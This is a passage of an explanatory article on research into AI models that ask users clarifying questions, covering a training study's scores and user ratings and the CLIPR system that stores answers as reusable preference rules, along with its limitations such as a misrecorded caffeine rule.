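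The table shows the results for finding which parts of a program to change, with each score out of 100.

| Training | Task | Low effort for the user | Respected the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three goals | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training for task success alone improved the model's work but made it worse at respecting people's preferences about questions. Training for all three goals gave almost the same task score and made the model much easier to work with. This model learned to ask about every vague request but seldom about precise ones.

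The researchers then had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained model, the original model or GPT-5. The trained model asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, and participants judged the number about right in 79 per cent. They rated the trained model 3.75 overall, close to GPT-5's 3.79, although it solved 71 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 85 per cent. But some participants complained about excessive or generic questions, and the trained model asked real people more of the demanding questions than the other two models did.

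### Asking once and storing the answer

A question is more worthwhile if the machine can reuse the answer. Asking whether 150 words is brief enough would save an average of 3 seconds on one email, which doesn't justify a 10-second question. Reusing the answer for 20 similar emails would save a minute.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that looks at examples of the choices it will face, asks the user about preferences that would affect them, and writes the answers down as a short list of rules. It then tracks how often its choices are right, and may ask again if that rate falls unusually far below its past average. It accepts a new rule only if the rule doesn't reduce accuracy on decisions the user has already judged.

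In a study with 30 people, CLIPR made the right choice in 84 per cent of familiar kitchen situations. A system that asked questions but kept only the transcript was right in 70 per cent, and one that learned from people's corrections was right in 61 per cent. In unfamiliar situations, CLIPR and the transcript system were nearly equal, at 87 and 85 per cent. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort than the system that learned from corrections.

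In simulations, CLIPR also used up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than that system did. This saves computing, but the user's work may not fall by as much, because CLIPR relies on people to accept or reject every decision and name the right choice when they reject one. That feedback could take more of their time than answering the questions does.

Stored rules can also preserve a misunderstanding. In one conversation from the study, a participant said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR recorded a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. For someone who eats at noon, that rule would wrongly exclude caffeine for two hours. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, so the system asks again only when its choices start to go wrong. A small error like this one might never lower its accuracy enough to prompt another question.
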